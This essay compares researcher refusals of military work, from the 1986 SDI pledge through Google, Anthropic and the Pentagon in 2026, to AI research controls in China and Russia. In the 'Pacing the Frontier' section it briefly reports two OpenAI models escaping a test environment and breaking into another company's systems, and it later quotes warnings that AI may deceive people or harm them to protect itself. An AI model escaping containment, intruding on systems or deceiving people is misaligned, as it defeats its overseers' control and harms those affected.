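By 13 May 1986, 3,700 faculty members and 2,800 graduate students had signed the pledge, according to Physics Today's *APS and Academy members polled on SDI; physicists mobilize*. The organisers counted majorities in 59 physics departments. That September, a report reprinted in Optics & Photonics News' *30, 20 and 10 Years Ago in OPN* put the share at 57% of professors in the top 20 departments. The Christian Science Monitor's *Scientists lining up for and against Reagan's ‘star wars’* reported a total of nearly 7,000 and a share of nearly 60% by October. These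 counts came from the organisers, but they are consistent. Support varied between universities. At Illinois, 53 of 73 physicists had signed by September 1985, while at Harvard only a third had by October 1985, according to The Harvard Crimson's *A Commendable Stand* (1985).

The pledge went further than most physicists would. In a telephone poll of 549 randomly chosen members of the American Physical Society, 62% opposed deploying an SDI system and 23% favoured it. But 77% approved of basic laboratory research on it, the work the signers refused to do.

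### Who took the money

Many other academics were willing to do SDI research. By August 1985 they had sent the SDI office close to 2,000 applications, and an official there told The Christian Science Monitor that he didn't get excited about "two or three universities that don't like what we're doing". At Cornell, one of the two campuses where the pledge began, between a fifth and a quarter of the electrical engineers had expressed interest in SDI contracts. One of them, J. R. Shealy, grew semiconductor crystals. Charles's *Low Profile for SDI Work on Campus* describes how Shealy saw the programme as a way to pay for that research rather than to shoot down missiles.

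Signers also had reason to worry about their other grants. Donald Hicks, a senior Pentagon official, told senators at his confirmation hearing that he didn't want the department to fund people who spoke out against its aims, even for basic research. Still, a physics professor with money from a civilian agency could keep the pledge without giving up a salary.

Scientists at government and industrial laboratories usually had little control over where their money came from, so for some of them, promising to refuse SDI funds would have meant promising to resign. These were the scientists whose refusal would have hurt the programme most, but instead of promising to refuse, they petitioned Congress to limit SDI to exploratory research. More than 1,600 had signed by June 1986, many of them working on SDI, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *‘Star wars’ under the gun*.

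Universities did only a small part of the work on missile defence. GAO's *Ballistic Missile Defense* (1993), a report by Congress's auditors, puts spending on missile defence from 1985 to 1993 at $30.4 billion. About $500 million of that, less than 2%, went to the category that included the university research programme and management costs. Even if every professor had signed and kept the pledge, the SDI office could have continued nearly all its other work.

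### What happened to the programme

The organisers knew this and were aiming at Congress. John Kogut, one of the Illinois physicists behind the pledge, hoped that slowing SDI's growth would give Congress time to reconsider it. Scribner reports in *The SDI 'Quick Fix' Is Fading Fast* that Congress cut the 1987 budget request from $4.8 billion to $3.5 billion. Between 1985 and 1993, appropriations averaged 29% below the administration's requests.

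But Congress was making cuts before the boycott started. The gap was already 21% in fiscal 1985, a budget that Congress settled in autumn 1984, months before anyone signed. GAO attributes the yearly gaps to disagreements over policy, goals and cost. Scribner also mentions an influential American Physical Society study of laser and particle-beam weapons. The physicists who wrote it had access to classified information, which they would probably not have had if they had been boycotting the programme.

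The pledge may have made the cuts somewhat easier to defend, since a congressman could point to thousands of physicists who had turned down money, but the evidence supports little more than that. The programme's aims narrowed only as the Cold War was ending. In 1991 President George H. W. Bush redirected it towards limited missile attacks, and in 1993 Bill Clinton's defence secretary renamed the organisation and gave priority to defences against shorter-range missiles. The budget request for 1994 was still $3.8 billion.

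Scientists in other countries joined in. In Britain, 545 of the 1,051 scientists in the departments canvassed by organisers signed their own pledge, according to Physics Today's *Hundreds of British scientists pledge to boycott SDI research*. In Canada, 750 science and engineering faculty signed a national petition against space weapons. Japan Press Weekly's *People’s joint struggle in 1980s block military use of outer space* (2016), a movement publication, reports 510 signatures from Japanese astronomers in 1987.

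Their governments took part anyway. By late 1986 Britain had received £25.7 million in SDI contracts. In July 1987 Japan became the fifth ally to join the research, after Britain, West Germany, Italy and Israel (Los Angeles Times' *U.S., Japan OK ‘Star Wars’ Pact* (1987)). Prominent Soviet scientists also denounced SDI, but their government opposed it too.

### Google and Project Maven

In 2017 the Pentagon started Project Maven, which used AI to pick out people and vehicles in drone footage, and Google supplied some of the software. In spring 2018 roughly 4,000 Google employees signed a petition against the contract and several resigned, according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*. That June, Google told its staff that it would not renew the contract when it ran out in 2019.

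The protest at Google is probably the best-known success of employee protest in AI, and it changed what the company did. The concession was fairly cheap, because the contract was reportedly worth only about $9 million at first, although managers hoped for much more.

The Pentagon found other suppliers. Palantir, a data-analysis company with many military customers, took over a central part of the work. In 2024 it won a $480 million contract for the Maven system, and a year later the Pentagon raised the limit to about $1.3 billion. The protest failed to stop the project, which grew far larger than it had been when Google left.

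Google's staff got a written rule in June 2018, when the company published AI principles listing applications it would not pursue. These included weapons meant mainly to injure people or to help directly in injuring them, and surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. Later that year Google dropped its bid for a $10 billion Pentagon cloud contract, partly because of these principles.

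The rule lasted less than seven years. On 4 February 2025 Google published new principles without the list, in a post co-written by Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind. Hassabis argued that Google needed to work with governments so that democratic values would win out. He later told staff that the principles hadn't changed. The remaining test was whether a project's benefits substantially outweigh its likely harms. A manager who wanted to approve a project could almost always conclude that it passed, whereas an employee could have checked a contract against the old list.

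### Anthropic's two limits

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was already selling to the military in early 2026, under a contract that ruled out lethal autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon wanted these limits removed, and in a memo of 9 January it gave all its AI contractors 180 days to accept "any lawful use".

No American statute bans autonomous weapons, and Turner (2026), in *Why I left Google DeepMind*, adds that mass surveillance with AI can be lawful because legislators wrote the surveillance laws without AI in mind. "Any lawful use" therefore covered much of what Anthropic wanted to exclude, even though neither side proposed to break the law. Pentagon officials replied that they had no plans for either use, and that no company should dictate how the military operates.

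In the last week of February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until Friday the 27th to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a "supply chain risk", a label meant for suppliers through which an enemy might spy on or sabotage military systems. Anthropic refused on Thursday. According to Fortune (2026), the Pentagon then ordered the military and all defence contractors to stop using Anthropic's products within six months. Hegseth had at first claimed that contractors must drop Claude even in their civilian work, but he backed down.

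This threat was far more serious for a company than losing one contract. Anthropic earns much of its money from other businesses, and many of them also work for the government and might have stopped being customers as a precaution.

OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon on the day of the deadline. It said the terms protected the same limits, though some analysts found wide loopholes in them. Fortune lists xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon among the firms that accepted similar terms. Microsoft also filed a court brief supporting Anthropic, so a company can object to how the government applied pressure and still agree to the government's demands.

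Researchers at Anthropic's competitors Google and OpenAI also supported the company, signing a brief in which they argued that its concerns were legitimate. The most senior signatory was Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, although Google itself filed nothing.

Anthropic brought two lawsuits. In March Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, blocked the government's measures while the first case continued, calling them "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation", or punishment for constitutionally protected speech. In April an appeals court in Washington declined, in the second suit, to suspend a designation made under a different law. Both rulings were preliminary, and neither obliges the Pentagon to buy from a company that rejects its terms.

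Anthropic's refusal does well on the first two tests, because the company could do the work and kept to its limits when that became expensive. It does badly on replacement, because a competitor stepped in within a day. The Pentagon had to pay to replace software it was already using, but there is no evidence that it gave up any project.

### Academics who had signed appeals

The academics who had campaigned against autonomous weapons did less to support Anthropic than one might expect. In the week of the ultimatum, the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI was holding a conference in Paris. Alex Turner, then a research scientist at Google DeepMind, asked the association's best-known figure, Stuart Russell, to get it to support Anthropic. By Turner's account, Russell agreed, the audience backed a statement almost unanimously, and the organisers promised a poll of members. The poll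 never took place and no statement appeared. Turner also says that Yoshua Bengio's office declined to make a statement.

This is only Turner's side of the story, and he was disappointed in these people. Russell had warned that he might not have time before the deadline, and he did call the Pentagon's conduct an "extortion racket" on stage. Even so, researchers had acted very differently in 2018, when 57 professors threatened a Korean university within weeks of learning about its weapons laboratory. In 2026 the target would have been the American government, which funds a lot of research and had just shown what it could do to a company that defied it.

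### How one employee tried to stop Google

Turner had begun by objecting to Google's sales of cloud services to immigration agencies, but he spent most of the spring trying to prevent a military deal without limits. He thought Google would not care if 100 research engineers quit, because AI companies depend on a few people who are hard to replace. He needed perhaps ten of those few, or only one.

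Turner chose Dean, who co-led the work on Gemini, Google's main AI model, and had signed the 2018 weapons pledge. He avoided relying on a larger group. He reasoned that if several senior people threatened to leave together, management could offer each a large bonus to stay. Once a few had accepted, the others would doubt that leaving could achieve anything and would stay too.

About 250 colleagues signed Turner's petition asking Dean to act. Turner also wrote 25 pages of proposed contract terms, including a review body that could advise against a contract but not veto it. If management overruled the body, the AI staff would learn of it in a yearly report. Hassabis referred him to two senior policy employees, who never told him what they thought of the proposal.

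The campaign may have slowed the deal. In March the New York Times reported that some Pentagon officials hesitated to rely on Google because it had walked away from Maven eight years earlier, in 2018, and that the Google signatures on the Anthropic brief had added to their concerns.

But Google signed the contract. Days before the news broke on 27 April, more than 600 employees had asked Pichai to reject all classified work, and some 20 directors and vice presidents signed the request openly. According to Turner, the contract includes non-binding wording that the military "should not" use the AI in certain ways. Google can't veto particular uses, and it agreed to adjust its safety filters when the government asks.

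Google says it reviews public-sector contracts through a consistent process that includes checking them against its AI principles. There is some evidence that it can still stop a project this way, since it apparently withdrew from bidding for a drone contract after an ethics review. The process is much less useful for a classified contract that covers any lawful purpose, because reviewers can't weigh the harms of uses they will never hear about.

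### The people who left

Turner resigned after Google signed, and turned down approaches from OpenAI's safety team. When he published his account in July, he knew of only one other person who had left over the deal, René Mayrhofer, a director in Android security.

Dean's case is the hardest to judge. In July Turner criticised him for staying at Google despite his pledge. Dean left in August, and Turner added a note saying that he had now honoured the pledge, while acknowledging that no public information connected his departure to the Pentagon. Nolan (2026), in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*, reports that news of the departure came minutes after Hassabis announced he was stepping down as chief executive, and that several other prominent researchers were involved. A signer who leaves for other reasons still stops contributing to the weapon,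 but his departure is weak evidence of the pledge's strength.

It is also debatable whether staying at Google would have broken the pledge. The signers promised not to "support" lethal autonomous weapons, and Google's contract doesn't order any. Turner replies that Google was supplying a military that wants such weapons and had signed away its ability to restrict them, so not knowing how the military uses Gemini is no excuse. His reading seems more natural, though the wording allows both.

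Two more DeepMind researchers went public in October. Andreas Kirsch told the BBC that Google's oversight was not good enough for military and classified work. Sofia Liguori, an engineer in London, had joined in 2023 to work on routing electricity more efficiently. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that she stopped working the day after the April contract by using up her sick leave and holidays. She also objected to Project Nimbus, Google's cloud contract with Israel. In her resignation letter she urged colleagues to "stay human".

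According to the BBC's report, quoted in Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026), Liguori believes her contract forbids her to criticise Google for the rest of her life. Other employees said they feared retaliation. Google replied that it has channels for raising concerns and strict policies against retaliation.

Four people have now left and publicly given the military work as a reason, compared with more than 600 signatures on the April letter. Others have probably left without saying why. The letter was a petition, so signatories who stayed broke no promise, but the share of staff known to have left over the work is far below the 31% of researchers who said in 2019 that they would resign or threaten to over autonomous weapons. Google still has the contract, and one current employee told the BBC that people at the start of their careers could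 fill the empty posts.

### Why "Pacing the Frontier" promises nothing

On 28 July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", and the number of signatories passed 1,200 within a day. They were worried about AI systems that design their own successors faster than people can understand or control them. A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into another company's systems.

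The signers wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" and asked the American government to support an international effort to develop them. Nolan (2026) points out in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that they did not ask any company to slow down yet. They also did not promise to stop working.

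Competition is the main reason. A company that slowed down alone would risk losing ground to less cautious rivals, including Chinese ones, and a researcher who stopped alone would run the same risk. Signers might be willing to stop if everyone else did, but a conditional pledge is worth little without a way to check that the others have stopped, for instance by detecting from outside whether a company is training a very large model. The signers ask for the means of checking, so their letter could be a first step towards a conditional pledge, although it does not commit them to making one.

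Other reasons are less flattering. Many signers wanted the option of a pause rather than a pause itself, according to Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to them. The list also includes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, who could hardly refuse the work and keep their jobs. OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the letter, as ABC11's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) reports, so their staff risked almost nothing by signing it.

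The laboratory scientists of 1986 also depended on the programme that worried them, and they also wrote to the government instead of promising to refuse. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who signed the 2026 letter, went further and called on AI companies to start designing ways to coordinate voluntarily before the government gets involved.

### What changed between 2018 and 2026

Google's two disputes involved the same company and the same customer, so they make a useful comparison.

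| | Project Maven, 2018 | Classified contract, 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Employees who signed | About 4,000, roughly 5% of the workforce | More than 600, roughly 0.3% |
| Google's rule against weapons work | None at first, then the principles of June 2018 | Removed in February 2025 |
| Other suppliers | Had to take over work Google had begun | Several had already accepted similar terms |
| Government pressure on companies that refused | Public criticism | An order to stop using Anthropic's products |
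| Result | Google left | Google signed and stayed |

The fall in signatures exaggerates the change somewhat, because employees had only a few days to sign the 2026 letter. But the labour market had also become less favourable to them. In 2018 AI specialists were scarce, and Google had to protect its reputation among recruits. Since then many more people have trained in the field, while technology companies have laid off large numbers of staff. In April 2024 Google dismissed about 50 employees after sit-ins against Project Nimbus, saying they had disrupted its offices.

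AI systems are also taking over some of the work. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude was writing the large majority of the code added to its own codebase. An engineer who mostly writes code therefore has less leverage than in 2018, but a few senior researchers may have more because they direct far more work. This weakens mass pledges and helps plans like Turner's, though such plans then depend on one or two people who may not want the role.

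The law has changed less. Employers in most states can still dismiss a worker who refuses a task on moral grounds. California's law on advanced AI, in force since January 2026, protects certain employees who report catastrophic risks, but reporting a risk is different from refusing to work on a weapon. Federal law protects employees who act together over pay and working conditions, which probably don't include a customer's use of the product. Judge Lin's ruling doesn't help Google's engineers, because the First Amendment restrains the government, not private employers.

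Politics probably mattered most. Donald Trump was president in both 2018 and 2026, so party alone doesn't explain the difference. In 2018 officers and politicians did little more than scold Google. By 2026 officials were talking about a race with China, armies had used AI in several wars, and the government was ready to punish a company for its contract terms. Google also had more to lose. In a memo to colleagues, Turner predicted that it would give in, citing its many government contracts and the antitrust cases against it.

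This makes the United States a less clear example of a country that tolerates refusal. Liguori and Turner could resign and speak to the press, which a researcher in a Russian military institute could not safely do. But the government used its buying power against a company that refused, and the usual measures of free speech don't cover that kind of pressure.

### Should researchers in a democracy serve its defence?

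The main argument against refusing is that by withholding their skills, a small, unelected group of engineers overrides the defence decisions of a government that voters elected and can remove, while engineers in China and Russia go on working. Critics add that the refusers enjoy the protection of the armed forces they won't help. Hassabis made a version of this argument when Google dropped its list in 2025.

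Much of this argument is right. Dictatorships do build these weapons, and a democracy without good ones could lose a war. An engineer who refuses because "someone might be killed" should explain how she would defend Ukraine.

But democracies have long allowed people to refuse military service on grounds of conscience, even in wartime, and building weapons is at least as voluntary as joining the army. Voters also haven't decided much about military AI. Congress has passed no law that settles when a machine may kill, and voters can't judge classified contracts they know almost nothing about. Turner adds that someone can fully accept the case for defending democracy and still want limits. His proposed terms would have allowed missile defence but ruled out targeting without human control.

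Other critics of refusal worry about pressure on colleagues. Jack Ruina, an MIT engineer who had once run the Pentagon's research agency, had deep concerns about SDI's goals, but in *SDI Boycott Violates Academic Freedom* he urged extreme caution about pressing other academics to turn down its money. Siekevitz, in *SDI Threatens More Than Academic Freedom*, answered that research money is itself the result of political pressure, so scientists should be free to resist it and to tell others that they do. Siekevitz seems right about persuasion, while Ruina's warning applies better to a department that would deny someone a post for taking the grant.

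A practical argument for staying is that people inside a project can influence it, as Sakharov tried to do while designing bombs. Hassabis, too, preferred taking part in decisions to having a formal oversight board. Turner answers that this involvement produced no binding limits in the April contract. It may have prevented something worse, but an outsider can't check that.

Whether refusal is undemocratic depends largely on how much it hinders the government. An engineer who quits withdraws only her own labour, and the government can hire someone else. If only one company had a model good enough for the job, its refusal would come close to a veto over defence policy, and voters could fairly object. In 2026, however, the Pentagon had at least six other AI suppliers.

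## State control over AI researchers in China, with Russia for comparison

In 2026, Google's engineers could resign over a military contract and tell the press why. The best-known refusal by AI researchers in China that year was a conference boycott in March, organised by bodies tied to the Chinese state. The organisers got nearly everything they asked for within four days, but nobody taking part was refusing to do dangerous work.

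### The NeurIPS dispute, day by day

On 23 March 2026 the American foundation that runs NeurIPS released the handbook for that year's conference. Under a new clause, the foundation could not provide services, including peer review and publishing, to institutions under US sanctions. The clause linked to a government database of these institutions. According to *AI Research Is Getting Harder to Separate From Geopolitics* (2026), the database included separate lists of firms under American trade restrictions and firms with alleged ties to the Chinese military. The rule would have excluded Huawei and Tencent, whose researchers regularly present work at NeurIPS. American law limits business with such firms but doesn't forbid anyone to review their papers.

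The China Computer Federation (CCF), the country's main society for computer scientists, replied on 25 March. In a statement reported by Guangming Daily, it called on all Chinese computer scientists to stop reviewing for NeurIPS and to submit no papers. It said it would remove NeurIPS from its list of recommended conferences and journals if the organisers didn't correct the rule promptly. Many Chinese universities use that list in hiring and promotion, so removal would have made a NeurIPS paper count for much less in its author's career.

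On Thursday the China Association for Science and Technology (CAST), the national federation of scientific societies, joined in, accusing the organisers of bringing "political hegemony into academic exchanges" (quoted in Tang, *China Science Body Condemns NeurIPS Over Alleged Politicization*, 2026). By then individual researchers were also refusing roles at the conference. Two Tencent researchers turned down senior positions, according to Caixin Global's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance, Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026). Tan Zhi Xuan, a computer scientist in Singapore with no link to any listed institution, announced that she would not referee papers, according to The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology* (2026).

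On Friday 27 March CAST stopped accepting applications for money to attend NeurIPS. It also said that papers accepted by NeurIPS in 2026 would no longer count as representative achievements in applications for CAST projects. CAST would still recognise a paper's influence if a Chinese national society had evaluated it fairly, which left researchers a way around the penalty.

Baptista reported for Reuters that NeurIPS reversed its position soon afterwards. NeurIPS (2026) apologised, blamed a miscommunication with its lawyers, and said it had never meant to restrict anyone beyond what the law required. The corrected rule, on NeurIPS's *Institutional Eligibility* page, bars only "Specially Designated Nationals", whose property the US Treasury has blocked, and people or institutions affiliated with them. Tang puts the number of Chinese entities on that list at about 873, so the conference did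 not drop sanctions altogether. The corrected page also wrongly places the Treasury's sanctions office in the State Department, which makes a legal miscommunication slightly more plausible.

### Why the organisers gave way

NeurIPS could not easily have replaced its Chinese authors, and without Chinese papers and reviewers it would have been hard to regard as the best conference in the field. *The AI Science Separation* (The Wire China, 2026) reports that in 2025 China overtook the United States in papers presented at NeurIPS, and Tsinghua University replaced Google as the largest contributor. The Hong Kong newspaper SCMP reported that mainland China accounted for about 44% of the contribution from the top 50 institutions at ICLR, another leading AI conference, in 2026.

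It was also easy for the organisers to give way, because American law had never required the wider ban. They were taking legal advice before they reversed course, and researchers outside China were objecting too, so they might have corrected the rule without a boycott, though the Chinese bodies probably made them do it faster. In 2019 the engineering society IEEE had also backed down from restrictions on Huawei researchers after Chinese academics protested, according to The Star's *China tech groups call for boycott of top AI conference* (2026).

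The boycott did well on the four tests. The researchers were able to do the work, at least some of them refused, and NeurIPS had no replacement for them and changed the rule. KAIST had given way in 2018 because it too needed the researchers who threatened to stay away.

### A boycott that the state supported

CAST works under Communist Party leadership, and the CCF is one of its member societies. These state-affiliated professional bodies asked researchers to defend the right of Chinese companies to take part in a conference. The government wanted the same thing. A researcher who complied gave up a publication, perhaps an important one, but risked no trouble with the authorities.

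Researchers who wanted to take part bore the risk. CAST kept its penalties after the apology, even though the rule it had objected to was gone. A Chinese scientist who had held a senior reviewing role at NeurIPS told The Wire China that many of his peers would not submit papers because submitting might look "politically incorrect" and damage their careers. Some of them may have been angry enough to stay away anyway, but it is impossible to tell how many from their absence alone.

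CAST and the CCF influence researchers through travel money, project grants and credit towards promotion. Withholding these would also put pressure on a researcher who declined a defence project. The CCF is very unlikely to call on its members to refuse to write targeting software for the Chinese army, and its officers would probably lose their posts if they did so.

Chinese researchers don't always follow these bodies. The CCF had lowered the rank of IJCAI, an older AI conference, but Leiphone's *IJCAI 2026 复盘局* reports that this didn't reduce Chinese submissions in 2026. Months after the dispute, the NeurIPS website still listed organisers from Peking University and the Chinese company Ant Group. Ignoring a ranking is much safer than ignoring the army, but these cases suggest that Chinese academics weigh official advice against their own career interests.

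### What the exit rules say

China's cabinet, the State Council, issued new rules on leaving and entering the country in July 2026, and they took effect on 15 September. Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026) gives the text in Chinese and English. Under Article 4, the commerce ministry and other State Council departments may stop a Chinese citizen from leaving if the person has violated rules such as those on export control or technology trade, and the violation "may endanger" the country's industrial or technological security.

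The same article allows bans of six months to three years for people who have been detained for passport fraud or illegal border crossing, or who have endangered national security by breaking the law abroad. DLA Piper's *China's new exit and entry regulation* points out that it sets no time limit for technology cases. Article 6 requires the authorities to give the person written reasons and explain how to challenge the decision. They can skip this notice if giving it might affect national security or a criminal investigation, so some people may discover the ban only at the airport.

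Song and Guan (2026), two lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, read the rules fairly narrowly. On their reading, officials can't ban someone only because of her occupation or employer, and the regulation doesn't generally require people to ask permission before travelling. Declining to work on a weapon is not a ground for a ban either.

But Song and Guan also advise technology companies to look closely at employees who leave for foreign competitors, and to consider whether even a conversation could transfer controlled technology. Suppose an engineer in Hangzhou resigns because her company has started working for the army, and accepts a job in London. Resigning doesn't break any rule, but if officials decide that she shared controlled technology during her job interviews, they can keep her in China indefinitely, and she may never see the evidence.

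Before the new rules took effect in September, a 2012 law already let State Council departments bar anyone who might endanger national security and interests from leaving China. The new rules mainly make technology an explicit ground for doing so. Chong Ja Ian of the National University of Singapore told AFP that such offences "can be vaguely defined and easily adjusted", and that outsiders will learn how China uses the rules only from actual cases (The New Indian Express, *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'*, 2026). Hamamoto (2026), in *China Will Restrict Exit for Technology Cases from September 15*, had found neither a reported case nor detailed implementing rules by 6 November.

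### What rests on anonymous sources

The controls that affect most AI researchers are less well documented. On 26 May 2026 Bloomberg reported that government agencies had begun requiring some AI specialists at private firms, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, to get approval before travelling abroad. The report, which Bloomberg Law also published as *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026), relies on anonymous sources. China had already held the passports of academics and staff at state companies for years. Nusca (2026) writes in *China restricts travel for top AI talent* that the focus on AI and the deeper reach into private business were new, and that it was unclear whether seniority or role decided who needed permission.

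In late September, Bloomberg's sources said the travel restrictions had been extended to families. According to a summary by Newtalk, a Taiwanese news site, the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives now needed permission even for short trips. This was not a total ban, and it was unclear whether it applied to the families of everyone under restriction. InternetUA, a Ukrainian site, adds that two sources in the same report said agencies had told several specialists that their relatives' trips needed approval. If the reports are right, a researcher who attends a conference in Paris may have to leave her family in Hangzhou, which gives her a strong reason to return.

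| Control | Who it covers | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| State secrets law | Staff with access to classified information, who need approval to travel | Published law |
| Exit law of 2012 | Anyone officials think may endanger national security and interests | Published law |
| Exit rules of September 2026 | People who broke export or technology-trade rules and may endanger technological security | Published regulation, no reported case by 6 November |
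| Approval for private-sector AI staff | Selected people at firms such as Alibaba and DeepSeek | Anonymous sources, May 2026 |
| Approval for relatives | Families of some AI and chip executives | Anonymous sources, September 2026 |

The September regulation can't be the basis for the travel approvals. Bloomberg's sources described the approvals almost four months before the regulation took effect, and on Song and Guan's reading, the regulation doesn't require them. Officials may be treating some private engineers as holders of state secrets, or may simply be telling companies what they expect. An engineer would find an unwritten instruction harder to challenge than a written ban, because she would have no decision to appeal.

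The reports are plausible because they fit an earlier case. The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, noted that in March 2026 China had reportedly barred two executives of the AI company Manus from leaving the country while regulators examined its $2 billion sale to Meta. In April the government ordered Meta to undo the purchase. But the Manus case was about a sale, and no source describes a travel restriction as punishment for refusing a project. The stated reason for the controls is concern that people will take technology abroad, though they would also stop someone from leaving for reasons of conscience.

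### Military-civil fusion and who can decline

Military-civil fusion is the Chinese policy of getting the armed forces and the civilian economy to share technology, laboratories and staff. Xi Jinping made it a national strategy in the mid-2010s. Much of it works through grants and contracts, so whether a researcher can decline military work depends on where she works and when she objects. Some American politicians describe the policy as if the army could order any Chinese engineer to work on a missile project.

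A professor at an ordinary Chinese university can usually avoid military work by not applying for it. She doesn't have to explain herself, and if asked, she can say she is busy with other research, such as medical imaging. She has more to lose if her department's budget depends on defence money, or if a large military grant would have helped her promotion. The state pays for most university research, so she can't easily turn to a private foundation instead. At Harbin Institute of Technology or Beihang University, which have long served the defence industry, avoiding military work would rule out much of the available research.

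In a private company, managers decide whether to bid for an army contract, and engineers who object after the company wins one have little protection. No law protects their jobs if they refuse the work on moral grounds, and China doesn't recognise conscientious objection even to military service. Chinese labour law lets most employees resign with 30 days' notice, but a company can bind technical staff to a non-compete clause for up to two years.

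China's state secrets law restricts people who leave classified posts from taking new jobs or going abroad for a period afterward. A researcher is therefore freest to refuse before she joins a classified project, when she may know very little about it. By the time she has learned what the system is for, quitting and emigrating are both harder.

Even a successful refusal probably wouldn't leave the Chinese army short of suppliers, because other companies would want the contract. CSET, the Georgetown think tank, found in 2021 that most of its AI equipment suppliers were private technology companies founded after 2010.

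The army can also use AI that nobody sold to it. In 2024, researchers linked to the army's Academy of Military Science described a military chatbot they had built from Llama, which Meta had published under a licence forbidding military use. DeepSeek publishes its models too, so even if an engineer there declined every army project, the army could still download her work. To withhold it, she would have to persuade the company to stop publishing.

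### What Chinese scientists say about superintelligence

Chinese scientists can say a lot in public about the dangers of AI. In an interview with a commentator from People's Daily, the Communist Party's main newspaper, Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences warned that superintelligence could lead to catastrophe if its goals differed even slightly from human values. He expects today's method of training models on human feedback to fail with such a system. In the excerpts China Daily published as *Superintelligence development* (2026), he argues for slowing down somewhat to make AI safe. He also says the countries with the most advanced AI, which obviously include China though he doesn't name it, have the greater duty to prevent reckless development.

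MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo by an American institute that warns about superintelligence, collects similar statements. Andrew Yao, a leading computer scientist at Tsinghua, warned in 2025 that large models will deceive people once the models are intelligent enough. Zeng told the UN Security Council in 2023 that AI could cause human extinction. In April 2026 he and Xue Lan, also of Tsinghua, publicly discussed the danger with the American senator Bernie Sanders. All three help lead China's AI safety institute, so their warnings have not kept them out of official favour.

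*US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024) includes earlier examples. Ya-Qin Zhang, who directs an AI institute at Tsinghua, compared AI to nuclear technology and wondered whether humanity would have been better off never discovering uranium. Computer scientists at Peking University wrote that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, would by default be catastrophic. Fang Binxing, best known for helping to build China's internet censorship system, warned in 2020 about AI systems that might harm people to protect themselves.

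These statements are as blunt as much of what American researchers say. They are also safe to make, because China's leaders say similar things. In July 2026 Xi called for measures "to forestall loss of control" over AI. China's UN ambassador said in 2023 that the world must make sure autonomous machine killing does not occur. The scientists may have helped persuade the leaders, as Soviet physicists sometimes did through Pugwash, but public speeches can't show who persuaded whom.

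Neither collection shows how common such worries are among Chinese researchers. MIRI chose statements that make China look willing to negotiate. Wasil and Durgin looked specifically for people who acknowledged extreme risks, didn't search systematically, and left military uses of AI to future work.

The quoted scientists ask for international rules, more safety research and sometimes a slower pace. In these statements, none names a Chinese laboratory that should stop its work, criticises the Chinese army or promises to refuse anything.

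### The missing public refusals

A few researchers in mainland China signed the 2018 weapons pledge, including Zeng, who has remained prominent. But no AI researcher in China appears to have publicly turned down a specific Chinese military project or resigned over one. There also seems to be no Chinese equivalent of the Google letters, or of the engineers who left DeepMind and explained why.

Hearing of no refusals is weak evidence that Chinese researchers are happy to do weapons work. As an invented example, suppose the army's suppliers ask 2,000 engineers to join weapons projects, and 5% of them, or 100 people, decline. If each refusal has a 0.5% chance of becoming publicly known, the chance that nobody hears of any is 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 61%. If only 1% decline, the chance is 0.995²⁰, or about 90%. Hearing of no refusals is therefore only about one and a half times as likely when 1% decline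 as when 5% do.

A lack of publicly known refusals would be much stronger evidence in the United States than in China that few researchers had refused. If each American refusal had an even chance of becoming public, 20 refusals would almost never all stay hidden.

The silence also matters because a norm of refusal can hardly form if nobody speaks up. A young engineer in Shenzhen who dislikes a targeting project may have several colleagues who feel the same and have each quietly found an excuse to avoid it. Not knowing this, she may assume she is alone. Many engineers could refuse privately without ever putting pressure on a manager.

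Chinese scientists sometimes speak out when research shocks them, as 122 did when they condemned He Jiankui's gene-editing experiment. But He wasn't working for the army, so the case may not show how they would respond to military research.

### Russia since 2022

On 24 February 2022, the day Russia invaded Ukraine, Russian scientists and science journalists published an open letter that held Russia responsible for the war and demanded an immediate halt to it. More than 8,000 people eventually signed. The letter was only a petition, but it was much bolder than anything Chinese scientists have published about their own army.

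That freedom lasted about a week. On 4 March Russia made spreading "false information" about its armed forces a crime punishable by up to 15 years in prison. The same day, the Russian Union of Rectors published a statement supporting President Vladimir Putin, which the heads of well over a hundred universities had signed. A student who had signed the scientists' letter might have found her own rector's name on that statement.

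Many technical workers left instead. In December 2022 the digital minister, Maksut Shadaev, told parliament that about 100,000 IT specialists, roughly a tenth of the total, had gone abroad and not returned. But he said four in five still worked for Russian companies. Many had left to avoid being drafted, or because sanctions had made their jobs harder, so the figure is a poor measure of conscientious refusal. The government tried to keep the rest by exempting many IT staff from the September 2022 call-up.

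Most of the people who could leave did not design weapons. Russian law lets the state ban foreign travel for five years, and sometimes longer, for people who have had access to important secrets. A programmer at a food-delivery company could fly to Armenia, but a missile engineer often could not. Russia has greatly expanded its production of military drones since 2022, so the departures didn't stop that work.

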